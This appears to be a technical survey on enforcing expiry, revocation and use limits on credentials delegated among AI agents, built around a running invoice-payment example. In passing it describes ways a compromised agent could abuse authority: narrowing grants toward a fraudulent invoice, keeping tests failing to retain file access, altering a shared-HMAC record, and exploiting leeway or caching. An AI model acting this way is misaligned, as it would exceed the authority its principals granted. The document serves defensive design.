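1. It verifies the signature on the planner's credential with the issuer's key, and confirms that the credential has a depth of 0, has no parent hash and has not expired.
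2. It verifies the payment agent's credential with the public key in the planner's credential, which proves that the planner signed it.
3. It checks that the depth has increased by exactly one and does not exceed the maximum.
4. It checks that the payment agent's credential expires no later than the planner's, has not expired yet, and was not issued before the planner's.
5. It checks that the four invoices are among the planner's twelve.
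6. It computes a hash of the planner's credential and compares it with the parent hash in the payment agent's.
7. It checks that the requested invoice is one of the four, and that the payment agent has signed this particular request with its own private key.

If any step fails, the payment system refuses the request. If the planner wrote "12:00" into the payment agent's credential, the credential would fail step 4. But nothing would stop the planner from creating it at 09:50, and the payment agent would discover the problem only at 09:55. With Kerberos, the planner would have received a shortened ticket at 09:50 and known the correct expiry time then.

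Step 4 also closes the loophole in start times by rejecting a child issued before its parent, such as a child issued at 09:00 under a parent issued at 09:30. Both drafts require every credential in the chain to be unexpired when the chain is checked, as in the shell model for certificates. Niyikiza also requires every system to set a maximum lifetime, and suggests no more than 90 days, so a root credential must have an expiry.

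The parent hash in step 6 prevents a credential from being presented under the wrong parent. Suppose a colleague has given the planner a second credential, for the same invoices but valid until 17:00. The planner uses one key for both, so the signature on the payment agent's credential would match either. Without the hash, somebody could present the payment agent's credential as a child of the colleague's. The payment agent would still lose access at 10:00, because its own expiry time is unchanged, but the log would show that the colleague authorised the payments, and revoking Mara's grant would not affect them.

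Asor's procedure covers most of the same checks in a different order and adds one for revocation. It doesn't compare issue times, but it refuses a request made before the start time of any credential that states one. It requires a valid signature on every credential and a trusted key for the root, but doesn't specify which key must verify a child credential. An implementer should add Niyikiza's condition that the parent's holder signed the child. Otherwise, anyone with a copy of the planner's credential could compute its hash, write a child credential for their own key, and sign it.

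A third draft, *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), puts the chain in a header of the web request. It has the same rule on time: each link must expire no later than its parent, and the verifier checks every link, not only the last.

### Limits on the depth of a chain

The monotonic limit keeps payments from running past 10:00 however long the chain is, but Niyikiza gives two other reasons to limit the chain's depth. A very long chain could exhaust the verifier's memory. Each further delegation also adds an agent whose choices the payment system has to trust, because a compromised agent can narrow a permission in a way that helps an attacker without breaking any rule. For example, if one of Mara's twelve approved invoices is fraudulent, a compromised planner could restrict the payment agent to that one.

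A depth limit can also be too strict. An agent that needs help but isn't allowed to delegate might share its own broader credential, which is why Niyikiza warns against low limits. Asor nevertheless recommends a low limit, such as five. *DelegateGuard* provides a little evidence that depth is not the most important setting. In its tests, none of the 45 attacks succeeded when the grant allowed more delegation than the task needed, but 30 succeeded when the grant included one unnecessary external destination.

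The two IETF drafts both call the limit `del_max_depth` but define it differently. Niyikiza's rule accepts a credential whose depth is less than or equal to the maximum, so a maximum of 1 allows one delegation. Asor's rule requires the last credential's depth to be strictly less than the maximum, so a maximum of 1 allows none. Mara's chain, with a maximum of 1, would pass under Niyikiza's rule but fail under Asor's. Asor intends the two drafts to converge, which would require resolving this difference, among other details.

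They also differ on whether an agent further down the chain can lower the limit. Under Niyikiza's rules, the planner can set the payment agent's maximum to its current depth, which prevents it from delegating again. Asor lets a child credential state a lower maximum, but the verification procedure compares the chain's length only with the root's maximum, so the lower one has no effect.

Neither draft limits how many child credentials one credential can have. Asor leaves that limit to the "issuing infrastructure", but this is hard to apply when the planner issues the credentials itself.

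### A design with no expiry time

*DelegateGuard* enforces delegation with a monitor that sits between the agents and their tools and keeps a table of who may do what. When an agent delegates, the monitor checks that the new grant is no broader than the old one in purpose, types of data, operations and destinations, and that the remaining delegation depth has gone down. The paper says that its implementation omits expiry and that deployments can add it as a further dimension. Nothing else in the design sets a time limit, so a grant lasts until someone revokes it or one of the grants above it.

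In five of the paper's tests, the researchers checked revocation by cancelling the main task and then having a worker attempt a transfer that had previously been legitimate. *DelegateGuard* blocked all five transfers, while a plain list of permitted destinations allowed them all. The paper says this matters because many agent frameworks keep work in queues.

But nobody cancels anything when Mara's hour runs out. A company could set a timer to revoke the planner's grant at 10:00, but if the timer failed, the planner would keep its authority. It would be safer to add two checks to the monitor, so that it rejects any new grant that expires later than its parent and any action under an expired grant. The monitor already checks the whole chain for revocations at each action, which takes one or two microseconds, so the extra comparisons should add little time.

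### An experiment with four parties

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested what happens to authority as it passes through several agents, using a made-up insurance claim and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. A client asks a patient's agent for a reimbursement. The patient's agent passes the claim to a hospital's agent, which passes it to an insurer's agent for a decision. A record of what the patient's agent authorised travels with the claim. It includes the permitted amount, the path so far, and a start and end time, all protected by an HMAC. Each agent also signs its own message.

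The researchers tried fifteen attacks, including impersonating the sender, changing the beneficiary, adding an agent to the path and replaying an old request. The prototype rejected fourteen. In the other test, they added the power to approve reimbursements to the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The path checker accepted this because it verified which agents were on the path but did not compare their permissions. They ran this test on the path checker alone, so it shows that the checker lacks this check but not that the attack would work on the whole system.

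The experiment provides almost no evidence about the monotonic limit. One of the fourteen rejected attacks used an expired record, and Donno and colleagues tested it once. The record has a single end time for the whole workflow, so there was no child expiry to compare with a parent's, and no test involved a delegated credential that outlasted its source.

All the agents that create or verify the record share one HMAC key, so any of them can alter the record and recompute the code. In a separate test, Donno and colleagues had the hospital's agent raise the permitted amount from €120 to €9,000 this way, and the altered claim passed every check. The same HMAC covers the end time, so the hospital's agent could presumably have changed that too. Public-key chains such as Biscuit's avoid this, because the hospital's agent could not sign as the patient's agent.

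The full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time, over 100 runs on one computer. It increased the message size from 513 to 3,870 bytes.

### Outages, revocation and a dishonest planner

If the issuer's server goes down at 09:45, a planner that makes its own credentials can still delegate to the payment agent, whereas one that relies on Kerberos or Token Exchange can't. The payment system can verify the planner's credentials with a public key it already has. To prevent anyone from copying a signed request and resending it, Niyikiza requires systems that perform irreversible actions to record every request they have accepted. If the payment system runs on several machines, they all need that record, so payments still depend partly on shared servers. A single credential takes up 1 to 4 kilobytes, so even a short chain often exceeds what web servers accept in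 a header, and Niyikiza recommends sending it in the request body.

Revocation is easier to enforce when the planner has to request each new credential from an issuer than when it can make its own. If Mara ends her grant at 09:20 and the issuer has a record of this, it can refuse the planner's request at 09:50. A planner that makes its own credentials can go on making valid ones until 10:00, because it doesn't need to contact any system that has recorded the revocation. Refusing new requests doesn't cancel credentials already issued, however, since a Kerberos service, for example, checks existing tickets offline.

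Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft, describes its loss as inherent in offline verification, and recommends short lifetimes. Asor lets each credential point to a published list of revoked credentials. The payment system keeps a copy of this list, so the delay before a revocation takes effect depends on how often the system fetches a new copy. For immediate revocation, Asor refers to Sweeney's draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), in which revocation happens in real time and passes down the chain. Asor describes the online and offline designs as two halves of one design. A server that takes part in every delegation already has the facts that the parent hash and the expiry comparison are meant to prove.

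A dishonest planner can't extend the time limit under any of the public-key designs if the payment system checks every link. With Kerberos or a well-configured Token Exchange server, the payment system has less to check, because the issuer has already compared the times. With offline chains, every service that accepts them has to compare the times itself, and a service that reads only the last credential would accept the planner's "12:00".

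The planner also keeps its own credential after it delegates. On an IETF mailing list, a reviewer who signs as Neil objected that deriving a child token in Niyikiza's design removes nothing from the parent, and asked what would stop an agent from sending a parent token back up the chain. The payment agent can't use the planner's credential at the payment system, because it doesn't have the private key needed to produce the required signature. It might still persuade the planner to use that credential on its behalf.

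Niyikiza's first version, from March, had separate credentials for delegating and for acting, so the planner could not have paid invoices with its delegating credential. The June version drops this separation, which gave only limited protection because a compromised planner could have generated a second key and delegated to itself. In either version, the planner can pay any of the twelve invoices until 10:00, even if it has authorised the payment agent to pay only four.

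## Enforcing the limit when an action is taken

Suppose the payment agent calls the payment system at 09:55 without going through a queue. The planner had authority to delegate at 09:50, but since then Mara may have revoked her grant, or the agent may have paid all four of its invoices. The issuer may also have made a mistake when it created the credential. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid at one point in a workflow and has since become stale, excessive or ambiguous. They note that a call can be valid as the first step of a task and invalid as the fiftieth. The payment system therefore has to judge each request by the facts at the time it is made.

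### Checking every link in Mara's chain

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives a procedure for this, called Algorithm 1. Each party in the delegation chain has an entry listing its capabilities and their time limits. The algorithm removes expired capabilities from every entry, then keeps only the capabilities still present in all the entries. If the requested action needs any other capability, the algorithm refuses it.

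Suppose again that Mara lets the planner pay invoices until 10:00 and read them until 17:00. A faulty issuer then gives the payment agent a credential to pay until 10:50, as an issuer would if it compared durations instead of end times. (Mara's own entry permits both actions all day, so it doesn't affect the result.)

| Entry | Capabilities | Left at 09:55 | Left at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Pay until 10:00, read until 17:00 | Pay, read | Read |
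| Payment agent | Pay until 10:50 | Pay | Pay |
| Intersection | | Pay | Nothing |

The algorithm lets the agent pay at 09:55 but not at 10:20, because by then the planner's entry no longer includes payment. A verifier that checked only the last credential would keep accepting payments until 10:50.

An implementer has to ignore the time limits when taking the intersection. Otherwise, "pay until 10:00" and "pay until 10:50" would count as different capabilities, and the agent could never pay.

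If the capability is present, the algorithm checks any conditions on the action, such as a maximum amount, and any rules about what the agent has already done in the session. It then decides what to do and records the decision. Besides allowing or refusing the action, the system can narrow the agent's permissions, change the arguments of the call, or pause the action while a person decides.

A grant can expire while an action is paused. If the system refers a payment to Mara at 09:58 and she approves it at 10:03, her grant has ended in the meantime. The architecture resumes a paused action from its saved state, so an implementer should run the expiry step again before the payment goes ahead. Mara may intend her approval as new authority for that one payment, in which case the system should record it as a new grant.

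The algorithm also accepts the faulty credential until 10:00. The stricter verifier in *AgentCap* compares each credential with a snapshot of its parent's limits, taken when the parent delegated, and rejects the chain if the child's lifetime is longer. The payment agent could not pay even at 09:55. This is inconvenient for Mara, whose grant is still in force, but it reveals the issuer's fault at the first request, whereas the fault could go unnoticed for months under Algorithm 1.

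### Two things missing from the algorithm's inputs

Algorithm 1 takes the chain, the proposed action, the policy and the state of the session as inputs. It also needs the current time to remove expired capabilities, but doesn't list it as an input. Tallam argues that the same inputs always produce the same decision, so an auditor can rerun a decision and get the original result. But if an auditor waited until noon to rerun the decision on Mara's 09:55 payment, the result would be a refusal, because the planner's permission to pay would have expired. Making the time of the decision an explicit input and storing it in the record would fix this.

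The chain also doesn't account for revocation, because it records the capabilities each party held when it delegated. Tallam deliberately ignores later gains and losses, arguing that a delegation should depend on what the delegator could legitimately pass on at the time. If the company removes Mara from the payments team at 09:52, her recorded capabilities don't change. The time limit will stop the payment agent at 10:00, but stopping it sooner requires a separate revocation check, such as *AgentCap*'s.

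### What the tests covered

Tallam tested a reference implementation on 5,000 random delegation chains, up to six levels deep. The capabilities it computed matched the formal intersection in all 5,000 cases. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a capability that the parent didn't hold. With a policy of 32 clauses, the mean decision time was about 5 to 15 microseconds, depending on the length of the chain.

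The times don't rise steadily with chain length, even though the algorithm processes each link in turn. A chain of one link took 11.0 microseconds, a chain of four took 4.9, and a chain of sixteen took 15.4. The check is clearly fast, but these figures are poor evidence of how its running time grows with chain length.

The implementation simulates the agents and the enforcement systems, and Tallam presents the results as a test of the procedure's internal correctness, not of a working deployment. None of the tests the paper describes uses an expired capability or a child that outlasts its parent, so the intersection tests, as described, could all pass even if the step that removes expired capabilities did nothing. The claim that no expired capability can authorise an action rests on an argument from the order of the steps. That argument is sound, but it applies to the algorithm, not the code.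 It would be easy to add a test that presents Mara's faulty chain one second before 10:00, at 10:00, and one second after.

*AIP* provides more direct evidence. In its tests, both of the protocol's implementations rejected all 100 attempts to widen a child's authority by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry. The paper gives only a total, so it is unclear how many attempts tried to extend the expiry.

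Checking the signatures as well takes longer, but still well under a millisecond. *AgentCap* took a median of 79.9 microseconds to verify a single token and 151.4 microseconds for a three-level chain.

These designs are fast partly because each request includes the whole chain. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes an alternative in which each token contains only a reference to its parent, and the service follows these references up the chain. Revoking any token would also disable everything derived from it, but checks would take longer as the chain got deeper. If each network lookup took 20 milliseconds, five levels would take 100 milliseconds.

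### Where the check can sit

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put a check, from a guard beside the model to the service that performs the operation. They find that a check close to the model can use more context about the task than one close to the resource, but is easier to bypass. Three of these places matter most for Mara's payments.

| Place | Information available | What it can miss |
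|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime, the program that runs the agent | The task, the plan and earlier steps | Calls made outside the runtime, and any delay after the check |
| Gateway in front of the payment system | The call, its arguments and the token | Calls that go round the gateway, and often the purpose of the task |
| Payment system | The operation itself and the state of the invoice | Earlier links in the chain, unless the request includes them |

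The five-plane architecture puts the decision beside the agent runtime to avoid a network round trip at each of the seven points where it checks the agent's work. *AgentCap* uses a gateway, and its security argument depends on the assumption that an attacker can't bypass that gateway. This is reasonable if the payment system accepts connections only from the gateway, but not if the agent also has an old API key.

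The payment system is the best place to enforce the time limit. Checking whether Mara's grant has expired requires only the end times in the chain and a clock, not the knowledge of the task needed to judge whether a payment serves her purpose. An earlier check also leaves more time for the grant to expire before the request reaches the payment system. If the runtime approves a request at 09:59:58 and a slow connection delays it by eight seconds, the payment system receives it at 10:00:06.

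Many payment systems can't interpret a delegation chain, so the gateway can verify the chain and issue an ordinary token set to the earliest expiry time in it. The payment system checks that time when the token arrives, and rejects the token if it has expired since the gateway's check.

Wherever the check runs, it has to finish before the payment starts. Tallam's architecture allows some enforcement systems to report back after an action and reverse it if necessary. This could work for a calendar entry, but Tallam classes an executed payment as something the system can't simply undo.

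### When the clock is wrong

A *monotonic clock*, which is different from the monotonic limit on credentials, is a counter inside one computer that never goes backwards. It measures elapsed time well, but it typically starts from an arbitrary point, such as when the machine was last switched on, so its readings are meaningless on another machine.

The payment system checks expiry times against its *wall clock*, which gives the time of day and can go backwards. If an operator or a synchronisation service moves the clock from 10:01 to 09:58, credentials that expired at 10:00 work again for two minutes, even though every credential in the chain still satisfies the monotonic limit.

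A clock can also be slow. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the example of Kerberos, where a server whose clock is well behind may accept expired tickets. A fast clock makes the server reject tickets that are still valid.

To avoid rejecting good credentials, engineers often add *leeway*, a short period after expiry during which the verifier still accepts a credential. RFC 7519, the standard for JSON Web Tokens, permits a small leeway for differences between clocks, usually no more than a few minutes. RFC 4120 recommends five minutes for Kerberos. Five minutes makes little difference to a ticket that lasts all day, but it extends the payment agent's ten-minute credential by half. *AgentCap*'s sample banking policy gives a payment capability a lifetime of 30 seconds, but with two minutes of leeway the agent could use it for 150 seconds.

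When a system's clock is slow, the error adds to the leeway. If a credential expires at 10:00, a payment system whose clock is 30 seconds behind and that allows a minute of leeway will accept it until 10:01:30.

### When the decision is out of date

A gateway that handles many requests may store its decision and reuse it, a practice called *caching*. If it approves the payment agent's credential at 09:59:50 and reuses that approval for a minute, it will accept requests until 10:00:50 without rechecking the expiry time.

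A gateway doesn't need to cache the expiry check, because comparing a few timestamps takes very little computation. It can more safely cache the result of a signature check, since a signature that matched at 09:55 will still match at 10:05. If it caches the whole decision, it should discard that decision no later than the earliest expiry in the chain.

A service that caches an approval can still miss a revocation until the cached approval expires. The same can happen when a service validates a token offline, because the token is in effect a cached decision by the issuer. *FirecREST v2* (2025) describes an interface to supercomputers whose designers accept this risk in exchange for speed. Its servers can miss a change in a user's role, so the designers rely on very short-lived tokens to limit the effect.

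### How late a request can succeed

These delays add up. Let *E* be the earliest expiry in the chain, *L* the leeway, *C* the most the verifier's clock can lag, and *H* the length of time the verifier reuses an approval.

At true time *t*, the verifier's clock shows at least *t* − *C*. A fresh check passes only while the clock shows a time before *E* + *L*, so the last fresh approval comes before *E* + *L* + *C*. The verifier may then reuse that approval for a further *H*. Any request it accepts must therefore arrive before

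*E* + *L* + *C* + *H*

The result depends heavily on the settings, as two illustrative cases show.

| | Tight settings | Loose settings |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry (*E*) | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 |
| Leeway (*L*) | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Slow clock (*C*) | 1 second | 30 seconds |
| Reused approval (*H*) | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Latest acceptance | 10:00:41 | 10:10:30 |

Under the loose settings, a credential issued at 09:50 for ten minutes could work for more than twenty minutes. Each setting looks harmless on its own, and different teams may have chosen them.

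If nothing may pass after 10:00, the issuer can subtract the total from the expiry time. Under the tight settings, it would issue a credential that expires at 09:59:19, and Mara would lose less than a minute. Under the loose settings, the credential would have to expire at 09:49:30, before the planner had delegated. Fixing the settings is better, and discarding cached approvals at expiry eliminates *H*.

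The formula assumes that a request goes ahead as soon as the verifier accepts it. But an operating system can suspend a program at any moment, and a cloud provider can pause a whole virtual machine. Suppose the agent runtime checks the time at 09:59:59, the machine pauses for twenty minutes, and the program resumes at the next instruction, which sends the payment. A second check by the payment system when the request arrives will catch this, but it won't help if the payment system pauses after that check.

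Timers can fail in a similar way. On Linux, the standard monotonic clock doesn't count time the machine spends suspended. If a program sets a ten-minute timer on that clock at 09:50 and the machine is then suspended for five minutes, the agent's access won't end until 10:05. The program should compare the wall clock with the expiry time when the machine wakes, or use the Linux clock that does count suspended time.

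### Requests that start in time and finish late

Suppose the payment agent has a larger grant and sends one request at 09:59:59 for a batch of 300 payments. The credential is still valid, so the payment system accepts the request. If each payment takes four seconds, the last one goes out at about 10:20. With a maximum running time of *D*, the latest possible effect is at *E* + *L* + *C* + *H* + *D*. Without a maximum, there is no latest time. A budget of one call, as in *AgentCap*'s sample policy, doesn't stop the late payments, because the whole batch is one call.

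Open connections raise the same problem. Some services check a credential when an agent opens a connection, then accept any number of messages over it. If the payment system works this way, an agent that connects at 09:59 could still be sending payment instructions at noon. *AIP* avoids this for calls to MCP tools by requiring the token with every call, even on an open connection. But if a single call returns a stream of data for an hour, the server checks the token only at the start.

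A service may also exchange the credential for a session of its own, perhaps lasting eight hours. The agent can then keep its access through the session after the credential expires. The service should treat the session as another child credential and end it no later than the earliest expiry in the chain.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) cites an older approach called *usage control*, which requires authorisation to continue throughout a long period of access, not only at the first request. For the batch, this would mean checking authorisation before each of the 300 payments. For an open connection, the server could check each incoming message and set a timer to close the connection at 10:00. For Mara's revocation to take effect sooner, the server must also check for revocations while the connection is open.

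Stopping exactly at 10:00 can do damage. If the payment system abandons a transfer halfway through, the agent may not know whether the supplier received the money, and may pay again. It is safer to finish the current payment, refuse the next, and report which invoices remain unpaid. But the server can usually cut off a download of invoices without harm.

Mara's grant should therefore state whether payments must start or finish by 10:00. If they must finish by then, the payment system has to refuse work it can't complete in time, which requires an estimate of how long the work will take. Even a check before each payment can leave a gap. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* notes that a credential may authorise the preparation of an operation whose final step then goes ahead without another check.

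## How long a limit should be, and what else can end a grant

All these checks enforce an end time that somebody chose. If that time is too late, a payment system can check it correctly and still accept payments that Mara no longer wants. If it is too early, the payment agent loses its credential partway through a legitimate job.

### The arithmetic of a time limit

Suppose Mara revokes her grant because an attacker has taken over the planner. A payment system that verifies offline will still accept the planner's current credential until it expires. If the planner makes *v* actions a second and its credentials have a TTL of *T* seconds, the most it can do after the revocation is

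*v* × *T*

It reaches this maximum if Mara revokes just after the planner receives a fresh credential. If she is equally likely to revoke at any moment in the credential's life, the average is half the maximum.

Shorter-lived credentials reduce this exposure, but agents must renew them more often. If *N* agents each renew once per TTL *T*, the issuer receives *N*/*T* requests a second. The exposure multiplied by the renewal rate is *vN* whatever the TTL, so halving the exposure doubles the load.

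A short TTL can also interrupt work. If a job of length *L* starts at a random moment in the life of a credential with TTL *T*, and can't switch to a new credential partway through, the chance that expiry cuts it off is *L*/*T*. If the job is at least as long as the TTL, the chance is 1. The following figures assume 10,000 agents that each take two actions a second.

| TTL | Most actions after revocation, per agent | Average | Renewals a second, all agents | Chance of cutting off a 3-minute job |
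|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 60 | 167 | Certain |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 300 | 33 | 60% |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 | 900 | 11 | 20% |
| 60 minutes | 7,200 | 3,600 | 3 | 5% |

The renewal rates are averages. If all 10,000 agents start work at 09:00 with one-minute credentials, the issuer gets 10,000 requests at 09:01 and few in between, so it should vary the lifetimes slightly. Even 167 requests a second is not much for a server, so load is a weak reason to prefer fifteen minutes. Outages are a better reason, because a five-minute outage at the issuer stops every agent with a one-minute credential but only about a third of those with fifteen-minute credentials, assuming that they renew only at expiry.

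The figures in the last column are easier to improve. Before starting a job, an agent can check how much time its credential has left and renew it if there isn't enough. Then only jobs longer than the full TTL get cut off.

The exposure figure counts actions, but some actions do more harm than others. If the payment agent may pay only four named invoices, and the payment system won't pay an invoice twice, the agent can make at most four payments, not 1,800, however long its grant lasts. An agent that can send any amount to any account could empty the account it pays from with its first payment, and no practical TTL would prevent that.

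### Counting uses instead of minutes

South suggested limiting how many operations a credential allows, because revocation may arrive late. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) develops this idea by analogy with computer processors. Each core of a processor keeps its own copies of data for speed, and a copy becomes stale when another core changes the original. Parakhin treats a credential as a copy of a permission and a revocation as a change to the original, then compares four ways of limiting the use of stale copies.

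| Method | How the revocation takes effect | Most unauthorised actions | Result in the fast simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | The authority notifies every agent and waits for replies | *v* × network delay | 500 |
| Periodic check | The agent checks its permission at intervals | *v* × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Time limit | The credential expires | *v* × TTL | 6,000 |
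| Use count | The agent needs a new credential after *n* uses | *n* | 50 |

A credential limited to *n* uses allows at most *n* unauthorised actions after revocation, however fast the agent works. If the agent has used the credential *k* times when the authority revokes it, *n* − *k* uses remain. After those, the agent must ask for a new credential, and the authority refuses. This argument assumes that something counts every use reliably and that the authority knows about the revocation by the time the agent asks.

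Parakhin's most prominent result is a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised actions, from 6,000 to 50. It comes from a simulation of one agent that makes 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time. The authority revokes its credential at the start, so a TTL of 60 ticks allows 6,000 unauthorised calls, while a use count of 50 allows 50. Parakhin chose the call rate, the TTL and the use count, which together determine the reduction. A use count of 600 would have given a tenfold reduction, and a count of 6,000 none. All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario is random. The simulation confirms that the program follows the formulas, but it provides no evidence about real agents.

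In a slower banking scenario, the use count gave no advantage. Ten agents each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick, with a TTL of 120 ticks and a use count of 60. Unauthorised actions averaged 32.3 with the use count and 29.9 with the time limit. This is roughly what the formulas predict, since an agent that acts every other tick makes about 60 calls in 120 ticks, which makes the two limits equally strict. A third scenario produced a 184-fold reduction, but its TTL was 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted only 300, so no credential could expire before the end.

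A use count of *n* is stricter than a time limit only when *n* is smaller than *v* × TTL, where *v* is the agent's speed in actions per second. For an agent that works at a steady speed, the count is equivalent to a TTL of *n*/*v* seconds and must be renewed just as often. At two actions a second, 50 uses last 25 seconds, and 10,000 such agents would send the issuer 400 renewals a second. Tallam's claim, in the paper on authorisation propagation, that time-based revocation is "architecturally wrong" for agents is therefore too strong, as is the description of Parakhin's work as a formal proof that it fails at their speed. Parakhin puts the overhead of a use count at one extra check per *n* operations, which is 2% for a count of 50 and 10% for a count of 10.

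A use count has an advantage over a time limit when nobody can predict the agent's speed. If an attacker speeds the planner up from two actions a second to 200, a one-minute credential allows 12,000 actions instead of 120, while a credential with 50 uses still allows only 50.

Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials. It would be safer to limit their credentials by both time and number of uses, since a credential limited only by uses stays valid until they run out. *AgentCap* does this by putting a call budget in each token alongside the expiry time. After revocation, an agent can then make at most *n* or *v* × TTL calls, whichever is smaller, where *n* is the call budget, *v* is the agent's calls per second and TTL is the token's lifetime in seconds.

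### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's simulation, the simulated agent keeps its own count of remaining uses and asks for a new credential when it has none left. An attacker who controlled a real agent built this way could stop counting. *AgentCap* puts the initial budget in the signed token but has its gateway track how much remains.

A use count takes away some of the benefit of offline verification. If the payment system runs on several machines, they all need to check the same count on every request, and they could check for a revocation in the same lookup. A use count is therefore most useful when a single gateway handles all of the agent's calls but can't contact the issuer for each one.

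Use counts are also harder to delegate than expiry times because, like the budgets in AOS, they need a shared total. If the planner may make four payments and tells two agents that each may make four, together they can make eight. *AgentCap*'s rule for creating a child token compares the child's budget only with its parent's, so it would permit both tokens, and something else has to keep the total at four. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out a similar limitation in *AIP*, where the budget only caps each token and the software that runs the agents has to track the running total.

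The obvious solution is to divide the count, but Zhu and Wang show how this can still go wrong. Suppose Mara authorises two payments and the planner gives one each to agents A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The planner assumes that A has failed and takes back the unused payment.
4. The planner gives that payment to B, which makes it.
5. A's original request, which was only slow, goes through.

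The agents have now made three payments when they were authorised to make only two, although the planner's sums were correct at each step. Zhu and Wang propose counting A's payment as used until the receiving system proves what happened to it. If nobody can ever find out, the planner permanently loses that payment from its allowance and Mara has to authorise another. They tested the protocol with a model checker and by deliberately crashing small test programs, but have not shown it running in production.

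They also prove that if two agents lose contact, a single shared payment can't remain available to both without the risk that both spend it, so the planner has to assign it to one of them in advance. Time limits don't have this problem, which is a good reason to use them by default and add limits on the number of uses only for actions where an extra one would matter.

A use count has the same weakness as *v* × TTL, because it limits how many actions an agent takes but not the effects of those actions. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging operations. The limit also applies to each capability separately, so an agent with ten capabilities could make 500 calls. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes budgets closer to what a principal cares about, including one for irreversible effects and one for cumulative damage. These budgets can only shrink as authority passes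 down the chain. In Mara's case, a cap of €20,000 on total payments would probably protect the company better than a cap of 50 calls.

### When single-use credentials pay twice

The strictest use count is one. Suppose Mara approves a €500 payment, and the issuer creates a credential that works once. The payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent concludes that the payment failed and asks the issuer for permission to make it. If the issuer records only which credentials agents have used, it issues a new one for the same approval, and the supplier receives €1,000 even though the agent used each credential only once.

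Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this *semantic replay*. They tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, leaving the agent unsure whether each action had succeeded. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after a timeout. Because every run had an uncertain outcome by design, these figures don't show how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use, but they suggest that repetition is common when a reply goes missing.

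The CapLease system keeps a lasting record of each approval, identified by the action and the person's confirmation. If an agent asks again, it gets the existing record instead of a new permission. Before a payment, one worker marks the record as "prepared", which prevents any other worker from doing so. That worker then sends the payment with a fixed reference number called an *idempotency key*. If the worker has to retry, it uses the same key, so the payment system can recognise the repeat and return the earlier result without paying again.

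In the researchers' tests, CapLease prevented every duplicate when the receiving system honoured the key. A plain server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so a company can get this protection without a new token format. However, it needs a payment system that recognises repeated keys, because some effects happened twice when the researchers tested a receiving system that didn't.

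The issuer also has to recognise when two differently written requests mean the same thing. In one benchmark, general matching missed 13.9% of equivalent requests, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. Invoices are easy to match because each has a number, whereas "email the supplier about the delay" could take many forms.

### Ending a grant when the task ends

Suppose the planner finishes all twelve of Mara's invoices by 09:15. Its grant lasts until 10:00, so for 45 minutes it holds authority it no longer needs. This is one form of the authorization decay that Surapani and colleagues describe. A credential may also expire mid-task, and the system that reauthorises the agent may have no record of what the task was for. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a system track the life of the task as well as that of the token. The events they say should trigger revocation include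 completion of the task, cancellation of the workflow, removal of a tool, and a change of prompt or model.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system of this kind built for coding agents. PORTICO sits between the agent and its tools and enforces a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent can access at the start, what it may request later, what it may never access, and which events end a temporary grant.

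In the running example, an agent must add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and that file's tests. When it needs a second file, it requests access from PORTICO, which checks the contract and issues a *handle*, a reference that works only under that grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The agent may still have the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new grant.

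The agent can't end or extend a grant by claiming that it has finished, because the model's account of its progress may be wrong or an attacker may have influenced it. PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as tests it ran itself, a signal from the program managing the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same points but never withdrew them. In ten runs where the agent tried to reread a file after its grant had ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed them. In six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, PORTICO stopped all six and the other version stopped none. The difference between the two versions made these results almost inevitable. They show that the withdrawal works, but they don't measure how often agents misuse leftover access.

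Withdrawing grants can stop agents from finishing useful work. In a supplementary set of 42 runs, PORTICO completed 31 tasks and the version without withdrawal completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended grants too early or provided no trusted way to reopen them, and to agents that didn't ask for a new grant. In a larger set of 185 runs, PORTICO completed 161, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools. Some of those failures had other causes, such as grants that were too narrow. In the main test, every version completed all fourteen tasks, which came from real software projects. The number of unfinished tasks seems to depend heavily on the quality of the contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long it takes to write a good one.

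An event such as passing tests is also a weak upper limit, because the agent can influence it. In the example, the agent can edit both the code and one of the test files. A compromised agent could keep the tests failing to retain its access to the second file until the workflow moved to its next phase.

Mara's grant could end when the payment system confirms the twelfth payment. This is a better event than the planner's report that it has finished, or the moment when the last job enters the queue, since neither proves that anyone has been paid. But if a bank rejects one invoice, the twelfth confirmation may never arrive, so the grant still needs its 10:00 expiry. The system should end the grant at whichever comes first. (A payment already under way when the grant ends is a separate problem, which PORTICO's tests avoid by handling one request at a time.)

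### How often to ask Mara again

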